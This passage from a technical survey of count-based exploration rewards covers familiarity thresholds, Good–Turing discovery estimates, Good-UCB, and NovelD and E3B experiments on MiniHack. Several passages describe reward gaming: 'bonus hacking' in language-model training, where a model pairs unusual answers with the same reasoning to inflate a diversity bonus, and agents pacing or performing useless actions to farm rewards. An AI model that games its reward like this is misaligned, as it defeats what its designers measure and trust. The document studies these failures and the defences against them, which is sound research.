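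An object with two labels therefore yields about twice as much reward as an object with one. This suits the purpose, because objects that confuse the detector are good ones for people to label. But the reward does not count classes learned. Every new chair yields a reward because it stands in a new location, and a large couch yields more than a small plant because it covers more of the map. Of the published rewards described here, this one is closest to a reward for new object classes, but it has no point at which a class becomes familiar.

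Under a newly-familiar-type count, the same wavering would let an agent earn rewards for types that don't exist in its world. Suppose a classifier is wrong 5% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 20 such types, including lamps. If the agent stares at a stone, the classifier will label it "lamp" about once every 400 looks. With k = 2, two stones are enough to make lamps familiar, and with enough staring, the same two stones will make the other 19 types familiar too.

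The program can prevent this by giving each object one permanent label, perhaps the most common result from several looks. Staring then earns nothing, and a false type becomes familiar only if k different objects get the same wrong label. If the agent meets 100 objects and 5% of the permanent labels are wrong in the way just described, the expected number of false familiar types is:

| k | False familiar types |
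|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.04 |

The threshold also filters out random errors, but it gives little protection against systematic ones. If the classifier labels every weathered stone "skull", two such stones make skulls familiar. Because labels are permanent, early mistakes are never corrected. The program also has to recognise the same object from every angle.

*Count Counts* (2025) uses a related filter for a count-based bonus in language-model training. The filter keeps a high bonus only where several neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) also have one, which removes isolated spikes. It also limits the total, because a bonus on too many tokens would encourage aimless exploration.

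Errors are likely to make up a larger share of discoveries as training goes on, because the system can run out of real things to find but can still make mistakes. *FoundObj* (2026), for example, describes a system that learns to pick out objects in 3D scans without labels. After 50 rounds of training, it had proposed 10,408 objects, and 26.6% of them matched a real object. Only 10.3% of the 1,374 new proposals at round 300 did. These were individual objects, not types, and a real object that nobody had annotated would count as a mistake. But the pattern suggests designers should check late discoveries more carefully than early ones.

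### Deleted records and lasting interest

With an episodic record, the agent could earn 3 from the same tour in every episode, just as it could repeat a route over the same tiles. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which resets lead an agent to avoid one place entirely. The agent starts at A and can go to B or D. From B it can move back and forth to C, while D is a dead end. If visit counts reset at the start of each episode, B and C count as new each time. Together they give more reward than D, so the best policy never visits D.

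A permanent record avoids this and takes little space. Once a type is familiar, the program can delete its individual instances and keep a single mark. A type that isn't yet familiar needs at most k − 1 stored instances, so a record of 1,000 types with k = 5 never holds more than 4,000 instances. The mark has to be permanent, or the agent could earn the reward again by relearning the type.

The main drawback is that the rewards run out. On the grid, an agent with a permanent record can earn at most 3 in its whole life. Parisi and colleagues point out that when every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, which is a serious problem for an agent that has no task. They therefore reset their counts at random, with a probability of at most 1 − γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, this means an average of at least 100 steps between resets. Random resets would also let familiar types earn rewards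 again, but the agent could not trigger them, unlike the resets the Atari agent triggered by losing lives. With a permanent record, an agent also gets no reward for relearning a type it has really forgotten.

Some kinds of thing may remain worth exploring after they are familiar. Parisi and colleagues note that people still feel like pressing doorbells after they have pressed hundreds. In their grid worlds, keys are interesting because they open doors. A reward that counts newly familiar types would give nothing for a key once the agent was familiar with keys, even if that key opened an unexplored room.

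Parisi and colleagues' bonus is 1/(N(s') + N(change)), where N(s') is the count for the new state and N(change) is the count for the way the environment has just changed. A new state reached by a change that has happened 99 times earns 1/100. If the change is also new, it earns 1/2. Picking up a key therefore earns more than walking into an empty corner. They first train an exploration policy with this bonus, then freeze the policy and let it influence the agent's choices while the agent learns a task. The agent can therefore keep favoring keys even though it no longer receives the bonus.

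### Distinct encodings in the SocialAI School

In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) use a bonus that doesn't depend on where things are. Their agents explore small grid worlds, often with a scripted character, called the peer, who can help them find an apple. The agent sees a 7-by-7 block of cells, and the contents of each cell are described by six numbers, called its encoding. The bonus depends only on the encoding, so two identical boxes in different places should count as the same kind of thing.

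At each step, the program lists the distinct encodings in view and calculates

T × tanh(sum over distinct encodings e of C / (N(e) + 1)^M)

where N(e) is the number of times the agent has met e in the current episode. The designer chooses T, C and M. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the bonus never exceeds T, however many new things are in view. With all three settings at 1, one new encoding earns 0.76 and three earn 0.995. An encoding that the agent has already met nine times earns 0.10.

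The reward is largest at first sight, so this bonus behaves like a count with k = 1, except that it fades gradually. It treats seeing nine boxes the same as seeing one box nine times, and the counts reset each episode. Kovač and colleagues also use a version that counts what the peer says instead of what the agent sees.

In pilot tests, the visual version of the bonus did best when the peer pointed at the right object, and the language version did best when the peer named its colour. Both beat two established bonuses, RND and RIDE. In a harder task, the agent had to make eye contact and say "Help, please" before the peer would give any clues. An agent without a bonus failed to learn this, while one with a count-based bonus succeeded in 97.9% of episodes.

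A larger bonus caused problems in an experiment on imitation, in which the peer showed the agent how to use an object and the agent then had to use it the same way. With the bonus at full weight, the agent usually managed the introduction but rarely got the apple, because it focused too much on the peer. At a quarter of the weight, it solved the training tasks but ignored the demonstration. It could not learn to use an unfamiliar object by watching at any weight.

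The encoding may explain the fixation. The six numbers for the peer's cell include the peer's last action, so one peer can produce several encodings as it moves and acts. This would be category splitting, with "peer turning" and "peer pushing" counted as separate kinds of thing. Kovač and colleagues report the fixation but do not propose this cause. A designer could test this explanation by leaving the last action out of the bonus while still showing it to the agent, which needs it to imitate the peer.

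### Rare answers in language-model training

Language models that learn to solve mathematics problems often receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward makes the models more accurate but their answers less varied. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that as a model settles on its answers to questions it can solve, it also tries fewer different answers on questions it has not solved.

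They count final answers to encourage variety. There are far too many possible chains of reasoning to count, but the models they tested gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many attempts. The bonus for answer a to question x is

min{1, √(1/N(x, a))}

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer during training. This is the graded count from first visits, with answers in place of locations.

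Song and colleagues guard against two ways of inflating the bonus. A checker treats mathematically equivalent answers as the same, so a model can't collect three bonuses by writing one half as 1/2, 2/4 and 0.5. They also prevent the training update from directly changing which final answer the model writes after a given chain of reasoning. Otherwise, the model could learn to attach unusual answers to the same reasoning, a problem they call "bonus hacking". The checker needs a clear test for whether two answers are equivalent, which is available in mathematics but not in essay writing.

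Song and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The plain bonus helped both solve more of the training questions but did not reliably improve their results on new ones. The researchers suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers caused this. One attempt is enough to show that an answer to these problems is wrong, so there is nothing more to learn from repeating it. A familiarity threshold above 1 would therefore make little sense for wrong answers.

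Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times, nothing the fourth time, and a penalty after that. This version improved test results for both models and was the best of the three count-based versions in most comparisons. Its threshold works in the opposite direction from that of a newly-familiar-type count, because the model earns most before the answer is familiar and loses reward afterwards.

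Another version penalises an answer for matching others in the same batch of attempts. On unsolved questions, it raised the average number of distinct answers in a batch of eight from 4.8 to 5.4. But the comparison covers only one batch, so in principle a model could give the same eight distinct wrong answers in every batch and avoid any penalty. A count kept across batches has the opposite weakness, because a model could fill a whole batch with the answer it has given least often.

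Song and colleagues also prove that grouping by answer does not guarantee faster learning. In their simplified model, many possible choices lead to a few outcomes, and the reward depends only on the outcome. Learning can still be as slow as if every choice were unrelated. It speeds up only if we also assume that learning from one choice carries over to others with the same outcome. Leffler and colleagues similarly found that types alone were not enough.

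Other methods measure variety in the text itself. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses based on the model's uncertainty, RND and distances between embeddings, alongside the count of final answers. Text can differ in many ways without containing a new idea. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), rewarding diversity in all responses, or only in wrong ones, led the model to write increasingly long responses, and its test results fell sharply. A length penalty limited the growth, but the results remained poor. The reward worked only when restricted to correct responses.

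## How quickly new types run out

If a world has a limited number of types and the agent keeps a permanent record, the agent discovers new types more and more slowly, because common types turn up almost at once and rare ones can take a very long time. Statisticians have studied the same pattern in moths, words and collectable cards, and their formulas can be used to calculate how fast the rewards decline.

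### The expected number of types

Suppose each encounter is an independent random draw that produces type i with probability p_i. A single encounter misses type i with probability 1 − p_i, and n encounters all miss it with probability (1 − p_i)ⁿ. The agent has therefore met the type with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities over all the types gives the expected number of types met:

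Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ]

With a familiarity threshold of k, we also have to exclude types the agent has met fewer than k times. The probability of meeting type i exactly r times is C(n, r) × p_iʳ × (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻ʳ, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the n encounters. The expected number of types met at least k times is the sum over types of

1 − (the probabilities of exactly 0, 1, …, k − 1 meetings)

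*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) uses the same formulas for worlds with infinitely many types.

For example, suppose a world has the same proportions as the grid (1/2 stones, 1/4 trees, 1/6 mushrooms and 1/12 wells) and is so large that the agent practically never meets the same instance twice. After four encounters, the agent has met a stone with probability 0.94, a tree with 0.68, a mushroom with 0.52 and a well with 0.29, so it has met 2.43 types on average. The probabilities that it has met each type at least twice are 0.69, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.04, in the same order, for an average of 1.12 types.

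| Encounters | Met at least once | At least twice | At least three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.43 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 3.16 | 2.13 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 3.69 | 3.10 | 2.46 |
| 32 | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.42 |

### What this means for training

With k = 1, the first encounter always earns a reward. The fifth has a 25% chance of earning one, the 17th a 3% chance and the 33rd a 0.6% chance. By then, the curiosity reward, which was supposed to solve the problem of sparse rewards, is itself sparse.

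A higher threshold delays the rewards. With k = 2, the agent earns nothing on the first encounter, its chance of a reward peaks at 40% on the third, and it still has a 7% chance on the 17th. The delay is much longer in a world with many types. If there are 1,000 equally common types, an agent with k = 2 waits about 40 encounters on average for its first reward, because it earns nothing until a type repeats.

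How long it takes to make every type familiar depends mostly on the rarest types. An exact formula in *Terminal Defects, Growing Multiplicity, and Variance Extremality* (Long, 2026) gives an average of 14.7 encounters to meet all four types once and 26.7 to meet them all twice. Wells account for most of this, since the agent needs 12 encounters on average to meet one and 24 to meet two. If the four types were equally common, the averages would be 8.3 and 14.2.

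When many types are equally common, finding a second instance of each takes fewer additional encounters than finding the first. For 1,000 such types, Long's approximation gives about 7,500 encounters to meet every type once and 9,900 to meet every type twice, an increase of about a third. The increase is small because the agent has already met most of the other types several times by the time the last one appears. But *The Coupon Collector's Problem Revisited* (2014) points out that frequencies are unequal in practically all applications, so a few rare types will probably delay the final rewards.

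### The Good–Turing estimate

An agent doesn't usually know how common each type is, or even how many types there are. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, shows how to estimate the chance of a discovery without this information. If n₁ is the number of types the agent has met exactly once in n encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about

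n₁/n

Good credits the underlying formula to Alan Turing, and statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose an agent has met nine stones, six trees, three mushrooms, one well and one bridge. It has met two types exactly once in 20 encounters, so the estimate is 2/20, or 10%.

This works because the encounters are independent, so any of the 20 could equally well have come last. The last encounter is a discovery only if its type doesn't appear among the other 19. A stone would not have been a discovery, because eight other stones would have come before it. Only the well and the bridge would have been, so 2 out of 20 is a fair estimate of the chance that a 20th encounter is new after 19 others.

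The agent has to predict the 21st encounter, which is slightly less likely to be new, so the estimate is a little too high on average. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) shows that this average overestimate is never more than 1/n.

Good worked through four sets of data:

| Sample | Size | Types | Seen once | Chance the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
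| Moths in a light trap | 15,609 | 240 | 35 | 0.2% |
| Words in American newspapers | 43,989 | 6,001 | 2,976 | 7% |
| Nouns in an essay by Macaulay | 8,045 | 2,048 | 990 | 12% |
| Chess openings in a magazine | 385 | 174 | 126 | 33% |

The moth trap had almost stopped producing new species, while the newspapers were still producing new words in a sample nearly three times as large. For worlds with a long tail of rare types, like the newspapers, Ben-Hamou and colleagues give a formula for the number of discoveries from doubling the sample. From Good's newspaper figures, it predicts about 2,460 new words in the next 43,989. A permanent count can therefore keep producing rewards for a long time if the world has enough rare types.

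A single estimate can be far from the truth when the sample is small. If the five types in the example above were the only ones in the world, the real chance of a discovery would be zero, but the estimate would still be 10%. Bubeck and colleagues prove a bound on the error that holds whatever the frequencies are. The bound guarantees an error of at most five percentage points, with 95% confidence, after about 10,000 encounters, although the estimate is often much closer than that.

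### When to leave a region

An agent can keep a separate estimate for each region and leave when the estimate gets too low. *STADS* (2018) uses the same idea to decide when to stop fuzzing a program, which means feeding it randomly altered inputs and looking for crashes. Each new path through the program's code counts as a new species.

In one run, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had come up only once. The Good–Turing estimate was one new path per 142,000 inputs, or about one every minute and a half, so the run was worth continuing. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up once. The estimate had fallen to one new path per 1.3 million inputs, or one every 15 minutes, so stopping was reasonable.

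The time since the last discovery would have suggested the opposite, because it fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second. A single wait depends heavily on luck, while the number of types seen once is based on the whole record.

The total number of types is harder to estimate. At 12 hours, a related formula estimated that the fuzzer had found 77.6% of the paths it could find, which implies a total of about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. An agent that only has to decide whether to stay can avoid this problem because it needs only the chance of the next discovery.

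With k = 2, the agent also needs to know the chance that its next encounter makes a type familiar. Good's general formula estimates this as 2n₂/n, where n₂ is the number of types met exactly twice. As before, we can treat any one of the n past encounters as if it came last. It would make a type familiar if the agent has met that type exactly twice, counting this encounter, and there are 2n₂ such encounters.

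This number alone is a poor guide to when to leave. In the example with 20 encounters, no type has come up exactly twice, so the estimated chance of an immediate reward is zero. But the agent could still earn rewards by finding a second well and a second bridge. A better measure is (n₁ + 2n₂)/n, which estimates the chance of meeting any type that isn't familiar yet, and is 10% here. In the chess sample, Good estimates that the openings seen at least twice cover about 55% of future games. The other 45% would use openings that aren't yet familiar to a player with k = 2.

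### Choosing where to look with Good-UCB

When there are several places to look, the agent has to decide which to sample next. Bubeck and colleagues developed a method for this while working on the security of power grids. A grid operator may have more than 100,000 possible faults and only minutes to simulate them. The operator can use several models to pick out faults that might be dangerous, and wants to find as many different dangerous ones as possible before time runs out.

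In general terms, each request to one of m sources returns one random item. Some items are interesting, and the total reward is the number of distinct interesting items found. If every type counts as an interesting item, this reward is a newly-familiar-type count with k = 1.

The algorithm, Good-UCB, first makes one request to each source. After that, it always chooses the source with the highest value of

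(items seen once) / n_i + C × √(log(4t)/n_i)

where n_i is the number of requests to source i so far, t is the number of the current request, and C is a constant that the designer chooses. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate. It includes only interesting items that have come up once on this source and never on another. The second term is an allowance for uncertainty, which is large for sources with few requests. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", because the sum is an optimistic estimate of how much the source still has to offer.

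Suppose an agent has had 100 encounters in a forest, where it has seen 10 types exactly once, and 10 encounters in a swamp, where it has seen no type exactly once. The Good–Turing estimates are 0.10 and 0. With C = 1/2, a value Bubeck and colleagues use in simulations, the full scores are 0.22 for the forest and 0.39 for the swamp. The algorithm chooses the swamp because ten encounters are too few to rule it out. If the swamp continues to have no types seen exactly once, the algorithm returns to the forest after 21 more encounters.

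Good-UCB can run without any assumption about overlap between sources, but the proofs require that each source's frequencies stay fixed, that all draws are independent, and that no interesting item comes from more than one source. Under these conditions, the best possible strategy is the greedy one, which always picks the source with the highest chance of a new item. That requires knowing the true frequencies. Good-UCB has to estimate them, and on average it finds fewer items than the greedy strategy by at most an amount that grows roughly like √(m × t × log t).

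That guarantee is weak for short searches. With two sources, the full bound is larger than the number of requests until about 10,000 have been made, so it rules out nothing before then. It is also too loose for very long searches, where any reasonable strategy eventually finds almost everything. A poor choice early on leaves more to find later, so the gap eventually closes.

Bubeck and colleagues therefore also prove that, with high probability, Good-UCB reduces the unseen share on every source to a chosen level only slightly later than a strategy with perfect information would reach a slightly lower level. In one of their examples, seven sources have equally long lists of equally likely items, and the share of interesting items ranges from 0.8% to 51.2% depending on the source. For very long lists, their formulas imply that taking turns among the sources needs about 2.1 times as many requests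 as Good-UCB to leave at most 1% of each list both interesting and unseen.

Overlap between sources makes the greedy strategy unreliable. Suppose an agent can make two requests and has three sources to choose from. The first source always returns a stone. The second returns a stone or a tree with probability 2/5 each, and otherwise nothing of interest. The third returns a stone or a mushroom with the same probabilities. A greedy agent takes the certain stone and then has a 2/5 chance of getting something new, for an average of 1.40 types. An agent that uses the second and third sources instead averages 1.44 types.

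Regions of a game world would usually overlap in this way, since stones can occur in all of them. Good-UCB still did better than sampling each source in turn in a simulation with overlapping sources, where the interesting items were prime numbers. *Multivariate Species Sampling Models* (2025) deals with overlap more directly by using discoveries in one population to improve predictions about the others.

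The greedy strategy also fails with a higher threshold. With k = 2, an agent earns no reward for its first encounter with a type, so a greedy agent has no reason to try a place where everything would be new.

### What changes when the agent has to walk

What an agent meets next depends on where it is, and stones are often near other stones, so its encounters aren't independent random draws. This can make the Good–Turing estimate badly misleading. After 40 moves of the grid sweep, the agent has met six stones and nothing else. It has met no type exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although half the things in the grid are trees, mushrooms and a well. Independent draws from a large world with the same proportions would produce six stones in a row only 1.6% of the time.

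*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows that a longer record does not necessarily fix this. It considers a process that usually repeats its last observation and occasionally draws a new one from a huge number of equally common types. If the process makes a new draw 5% of the time, most types it draws appear in long runs and very few appear exactly once. The estimate then averages at most 5%, even while at least three-quarters of the types are unseen.

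Their solution is to leave out a window of neighbouring observations around each one as well, then check whether the same type appears anywhere else. A long run of stones then no longer hides that the agent has seen stones during only one part of its walk. The method works if the record is much longer than the time it takes for the starting point to stop affecting the process. The 40-move sweep is far too short to meet this condition.

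The proof also assumes that the process follows the same rule throughout, but training changes how an agent moves. In *STADS*, the researchers forecast ten minutes into a run that the fuzzer would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark. It had executed 83.3% by then, because it had changed which inputs it tried in response to its discoveries.

Good-UCB doesn't account for travel time. Suppose the agent meets something every five steps, and 10% of its encounters in the forest and 20% in the swamp are new types. The swamp is 200 steps away. If these rates stayed constant, the agent would find 6 new types in the next 300 steps by staying in the forest and 4 by walking to the swamp. Walking to the swamp is better only if the agent has more than 400 steps left.

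Planning a whole route is much harder than choosing the next source. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) study agents whose rewards have diminishing returns, so a visit adds less if the agent has already been to similar places. They prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward in every such problem, even if the agent knows the map and exactly where each move will lead. If the agent can jump to any place it chooses and almost always arrives there, their method can guarantee about 63% of the best reward, under further technical conditions.

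In one of their examples, an agent collects objects on a grid and earns a reward for each object in a group, but only up to a fixed number. This matches the version of the newly-familiar-type count that gives 1/k for each of the first k instances. The version that gives the whole reward at the kth instance doesn't have diminishing returns when k is 2 or more. With k = 2, for example, the first instance earns nothing and the second earns 1. Spreading out the reward therefore makes it possible to use methods designed for diminishing returns.

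## Experiments that change only what is counted

Published exploration methods usually differ in their learning algorithms, networks and settings as well as their rewards, so you can't tell from their scores how much the choice of count matters. A fairer test changes only the count. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* with NovelD, which rewards an agent for moving to a more novel state.

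### NovelD with four different counts

NovelD's bonus for moving from state s to state s' is

max(e(s') − α × e(s), 0) × (1 if s' is new in this episode, otherwise 0)

where e is RND's prediction error, which is high for unfamiliar states. Henaff and colleagues set α to 0.1.

Suppose the error is 2 in state A and 5 in state B. Moving from A to B earns the agent 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. Without the second factor, an episodic first-visit count, moving back would earn 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent could go back and forth between A and B and earn 6.3 per round trip until the errors shrank.

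NovelD and two similar methods, RIDE and AGAC, depend on an episodic count that their designers had treated as a minor addition. The researchers tested all three without the count on MiniGrid, the set of small grid worlds with doors and keys. On one task, none of the three learned anything. On the others, they failed or learned much more slowly.

The researchers then moved to MiniHack, a set of tasks in the style of the dungeon game NetHack. MiniHack generates a new map for every episode. At each step the agent receives a map drawn in symbols, a list of statistics (including its position, its health and a clock) and a line of text describing what just happened, such as "it's a wall".

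The original version of NovelD counts full observations. It failed on 14 of the 16 MiniHack tasks because the clock advances at almost every step, making nearly every observation new. The second factor is then almost always 1 and no longer discourages the agent from pacing. This is the time-stamp problem from the grid example, occurring in a published method on a standard set of tasks.

The other versions count only one part of the observation, so φ returns the position, the symbol map or the message. Nine of the tasks mainly require the agent to find its way to an exit, and the other seven require it to pick up and use an object.

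| What NovelD counts | Navigation (9 tasks) | Using objects (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Solves most | Fails on all |
| Symbol maps | Solves some | Performs poorly |
| Messages | Fails on most | Performs very well |

Two groups of tasks show why counting positions and counting messages give opposite results. In MultiRoom, the agent has to pass through a series of rooms to reach an exit. Counting positions works because visiting new ones takes the agent closer to the exit. The agent sees few messages on the way. In some versions the doors are already open, and the only message it can collect is the one for walking into a wall.

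In Freeze, the agent starts in a small room and has to use a magical object, such as a wand. It must walk to the wand, pick it up, choose the zap command, and then select the wand and a direction. Only the walk changes the agent's position, so counting positions gives no reward for the later actions. But the game shows a new message when the agent finds the wand, when it picks it up and when it tries to zap. Counting messages therefore rewards the agent at several points along the correct sequence.

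The most surprising result came from counting symbol maps, which succeeded in a version of MultiRoom with six rooms, lava and open doors but failed when the doors started closed. When the doors are already open, only the agent's own symbol moves, so each map corresponds to one position. Opening a closed door also changes the map, so every position the agent has already visited then looks new, and the agent can earn a reward for going back. If it opens five doors one after another, a tile in the first room can count as new six times.

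The agent in the earlier hallway example needed a reason to go back after it found the key, but in MultiRoom there is nothing to go back for. Whether old places should count as new after the surroundings change depends on the task, and a designer may not know the answer in advance.

### Collecting messages without making progress

MiniHack originally gives the agent 78 possible actions on the object tasks, and most of them are useless there. Some produce a message without changing anything in the dungeon. For example, an agent that tries to pay when there is no shopkeeper gets a message about the missing shopkeeper, and one that attacks when there is no enemy gets the message "You attack thin air."

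With all 78 actions available, agents that counted messages learned to perform many of the useless ones. Each message earns a reward only once per episode, but the agent can collect the same messages again in the next episode.

Henaff and colleagues found that no method they tested could solve the object tasks with the full list of actions, so they removed the irrelevant ones. The results in the table come from this easier version. The message count succeeds on these tasks partly because removing those actions also removed most of the ways to collect messages without making progress.

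Choosing a suitable feature also didn't help every method. The researchers changed RIDE to count positions or messages and tested each version on one navigation task and one object task. They tried six bonus weights, with three runs for each, and no run earned a positive task reward. RIDE multiplies its count by the size of the change in the agent's internal representation, and that second factor may have caused the failure.

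### The elliptical bonus

To avoid choosing a feature by hand, the researchers developed E3B, short for Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses. It is a new-memory count that resets every episode, and its embedding φ learns to predict the agent's actions, as in Never Give Up. The reward for a new observation is

φᵀC⁻¹φ

where φ is now the list of numbers for that observation. The matrix C summarises the episode so far:

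C = (sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over earlier observations) + λI

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that makes C invertible from the first step. The researchers used λ = 0.1.

In a simple world, this formula becomes a visit count. Suppose φ has one entry per state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else. C then has a single row for each state, and its only nonzero entry is the number of earlier visits plus λ. The reward is therefore

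1 / (earlier visits + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the reward is 10 for the first visit, 0.91 for the second and 0.10 for the eleventh. After the first few visits, it is close to 1/N, which shrinks faster than the graded count 1/√N.

With a learned embedding, the formula also handles observations that are partly familiar. Suppose φ consists of two numbers and the agent has recorded (1, 0) ten times. Another (1, 0) earns 0.10, a (0, 1) earns 10, and a (0.6, 0.8), which lies between them, earns 6.4. The reward is large when an observation differs from earlier ones in a direction the agent has hardly explored. The name comes from the ellipse around the recorded points, which is long in directions where the agent has seen a lot of variation and short in the others.

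This makes the bonus less sensitive to a single noisy feature than a bonus based on ordinary distance. Suppose the first number varies randomly between −10 and 10 while the second stays at zero. After 100 observations, a value of 10 for the first number earns only about 0.03, because the agent has already seen so much variation in that number. A change of 1 in the second number would earn about 10. Under ordinary distance, that change would be hard to notice next to jumps of several units in the first number.

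The protection is weaker if noise affects every feature. Suppose each observation is a random list of 256 numbers, scaled to a length of 1. After 256 observations, the reward for the next one would still average more than 0.9, compared with 0.004 if the agent had seen the same view every time. Like Never Give Up, E3B relies on its embedding to remove most of the noise first.

Henaff and colleagues (2023) compared the two ways of measuring resemblance more directly by combining NovelD's prediction errors with either the elliptical bonus or the nearest-neighbour bonus from Never Give Up. Both bonuses used embeddings trained to predict actions. The agent with the nearest-neighbour bonus did better than one with no bonus but considerably worse than one with the elliptical bonus. Henaff and colleagues suspect that a feature with a large scale can dominate ordinary distance, as in the example above.

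In the original 2022 tests, E3B received the full MiniHack observation, including the clock. After 50 million training steps, with five runs per task, it had the best overall score on the 16 tasks by a significant margin. It did well on both navigation and object tasks, while each version of NovelD did well on at most one of the two groups. E3B ran about 1.5 to 2 times slower than the other methods.

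Replacing E3B's trained embedding with a fixed random network made the results significantly worse. So did taking the embedding from the agent's own policy network, or keeping the record across episodes instead of resetting it.

Even E3B could not solve the object tasks with all 78 actions. Its agents also collected useless messages, probably because a message such as the one about the shopkeeper identifies the last action, so the embedding keeps the message. A television with a remote control could cause the same problem.

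### When to keep the record

In their 2023 study, Henaff and colleagues also changed how long the record lasts. They compared a persistent count, with a reward of 1/√N, and an episodic count, with a reward of 1 for the first visit in each episode. They varied the number of training maps and whether the agent counted positions or messages. The last column of the table gives results for the two rewards multiplied together. A score close to 1 means the agent almost always succeeded. Agents without a bonus scored close to 0 on every task.

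| Task | Maps in training | What is counted | Persistent | Episodic | Both, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| MultiRoom | 5 | Positions | 0.23 | 0.98 | – |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| MultiRoom | New each episode | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | 1 | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
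| KeyRoom | New each episode | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom | New each episode | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The persistent count of positions worked almost perfectly with one map but failed with ten. The exit is in a different place on each map, so the agent may already have used up the reward for going to that position while exploring other maps. The episodic count doesn't have this problem because it starts again on each map. The pattern was similar when the researchers locked the doors. The result with the persistent count fell from 0.72 on a single map to −0.23 on constantly changing maps, while the result with the episodic count barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.93.

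The corridors show the opposite problem. In a simplified version, there are ten equally long corridors, only one leads to a reward, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. Under an episodic count, every corridor gives the same curiosity reward, so an agent that settles on one has a 10% chance of choosing correctly. A persistent count reduces the curiosity reward for a corridor each time the agent walks down it, so the agent eventually tries the others. In the actual task, the agent had to find its way past several dead ends, and the episodic results varied greatly from run to run.

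The two forms also shrink differently, so this comparison changes slightly more than the length of the record. The researchers also tried an episodic version of the square-root form, which performed worse than the all-or-nothing version.

Messages suit a persistent count because they mean much the same thing on every map. In KeyRoom, the agent has to find a key and open a door, and a message about the key is a sign of progress wherever the key is. Counting messages even worked in MultiRoom, although it had failed on most of the navigation tasks in the 2022 study. The doors in this version start closed, so the agent sees "The door opens!" whenever it enters a new room. Leaving the doors open removes that message and most of the reward for making progress.

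Henaff and colleagues measured how much a feature's meaning changes between maps. For each value z that φ can return, such as a position or a message, they defined its worth on map c as

V_c(z) = the lowest value of V*(s) over states s on map c with φ(s) = z

where V*(s) is the best return the agent can achieve from state s. They take the lowest value so that z has a high worth only if every state with that feature is a good place to be. They then compared these worths between pairs of maps, using a similarity score that is 1 if the pattern is identical on both.

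For positions in MultiRoom, the average similarity was 0.47 with three maps, 0.28 with ten and 0.20 with new maps every episode. The persistent count's score fell too, from 0.59 to 0.02 and then to zero. For messages, the similarity was 0.95 in MultiRoom and 0.99 in KeyRoom, and the persistent count did well in both. The measure explains the pattern, but a designer would have trouble using it to choose a count, because calculating it requires the best return from every state, which means the task has to be solved already.

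### Multiplying the two records

Multiplying the two rewards gives the agent 1/√N for its first visit to a position in an episode and nothing for later visits in the same episode. The hundredth visit to a position therefore earns 0.1 if it is the first in that episode. The agent earns nothing by pacing back and forth, and it earns less and less from routes it has taken in many earlier episodes. In the table above, this version scored at least 0.83 on every task where the researchers tested it, including those where one of the separate counts failed.

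Adding the episodic and persistent rewards is less effective than multiplying them. Suppose two places are both new in this episode, so each has an episodic reward of 1, but their persistent rewards have fallen to 0.02 and 0.01. The sums, 1.02 and 1.01, are almost the same, but the products are 0.02 and 0.01, so the less familiar place still gives twice the reward. The program also divides the bonus by its recent spread, which keeps the smaller products from becoming too weak to affect training.

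The researchers tested both approaches on 16 MiniHack tasks without hand-picked features. They used E3B for the episodic part and prediction errors from RND or NovelD for the persistent part. Multiplying the two parts greatly improved the median score over E3B alone, but adding them produced no meaningful improvement.

The product was less successful with images. In simulated buildings, E3B did well, the product did less well, and the persistent bonuses did poorly because every episode took place in a different building. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the map is always the same, RND did well, the product almost matched it, and E3B did poorly. Each of these comparisons used only three runs.

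Episodic counts can work on fixed maps, despite E3B's result on Montezuma's Revenge. The episodic tile count in *Deep Curiosity Search* did well on the same game, but it used exact positions, while E3B used images embedded by a fixed random network. The difference between the two results may therefore come from the features rather than from resetting the count each episode.

### Testing the same bonus with different memories

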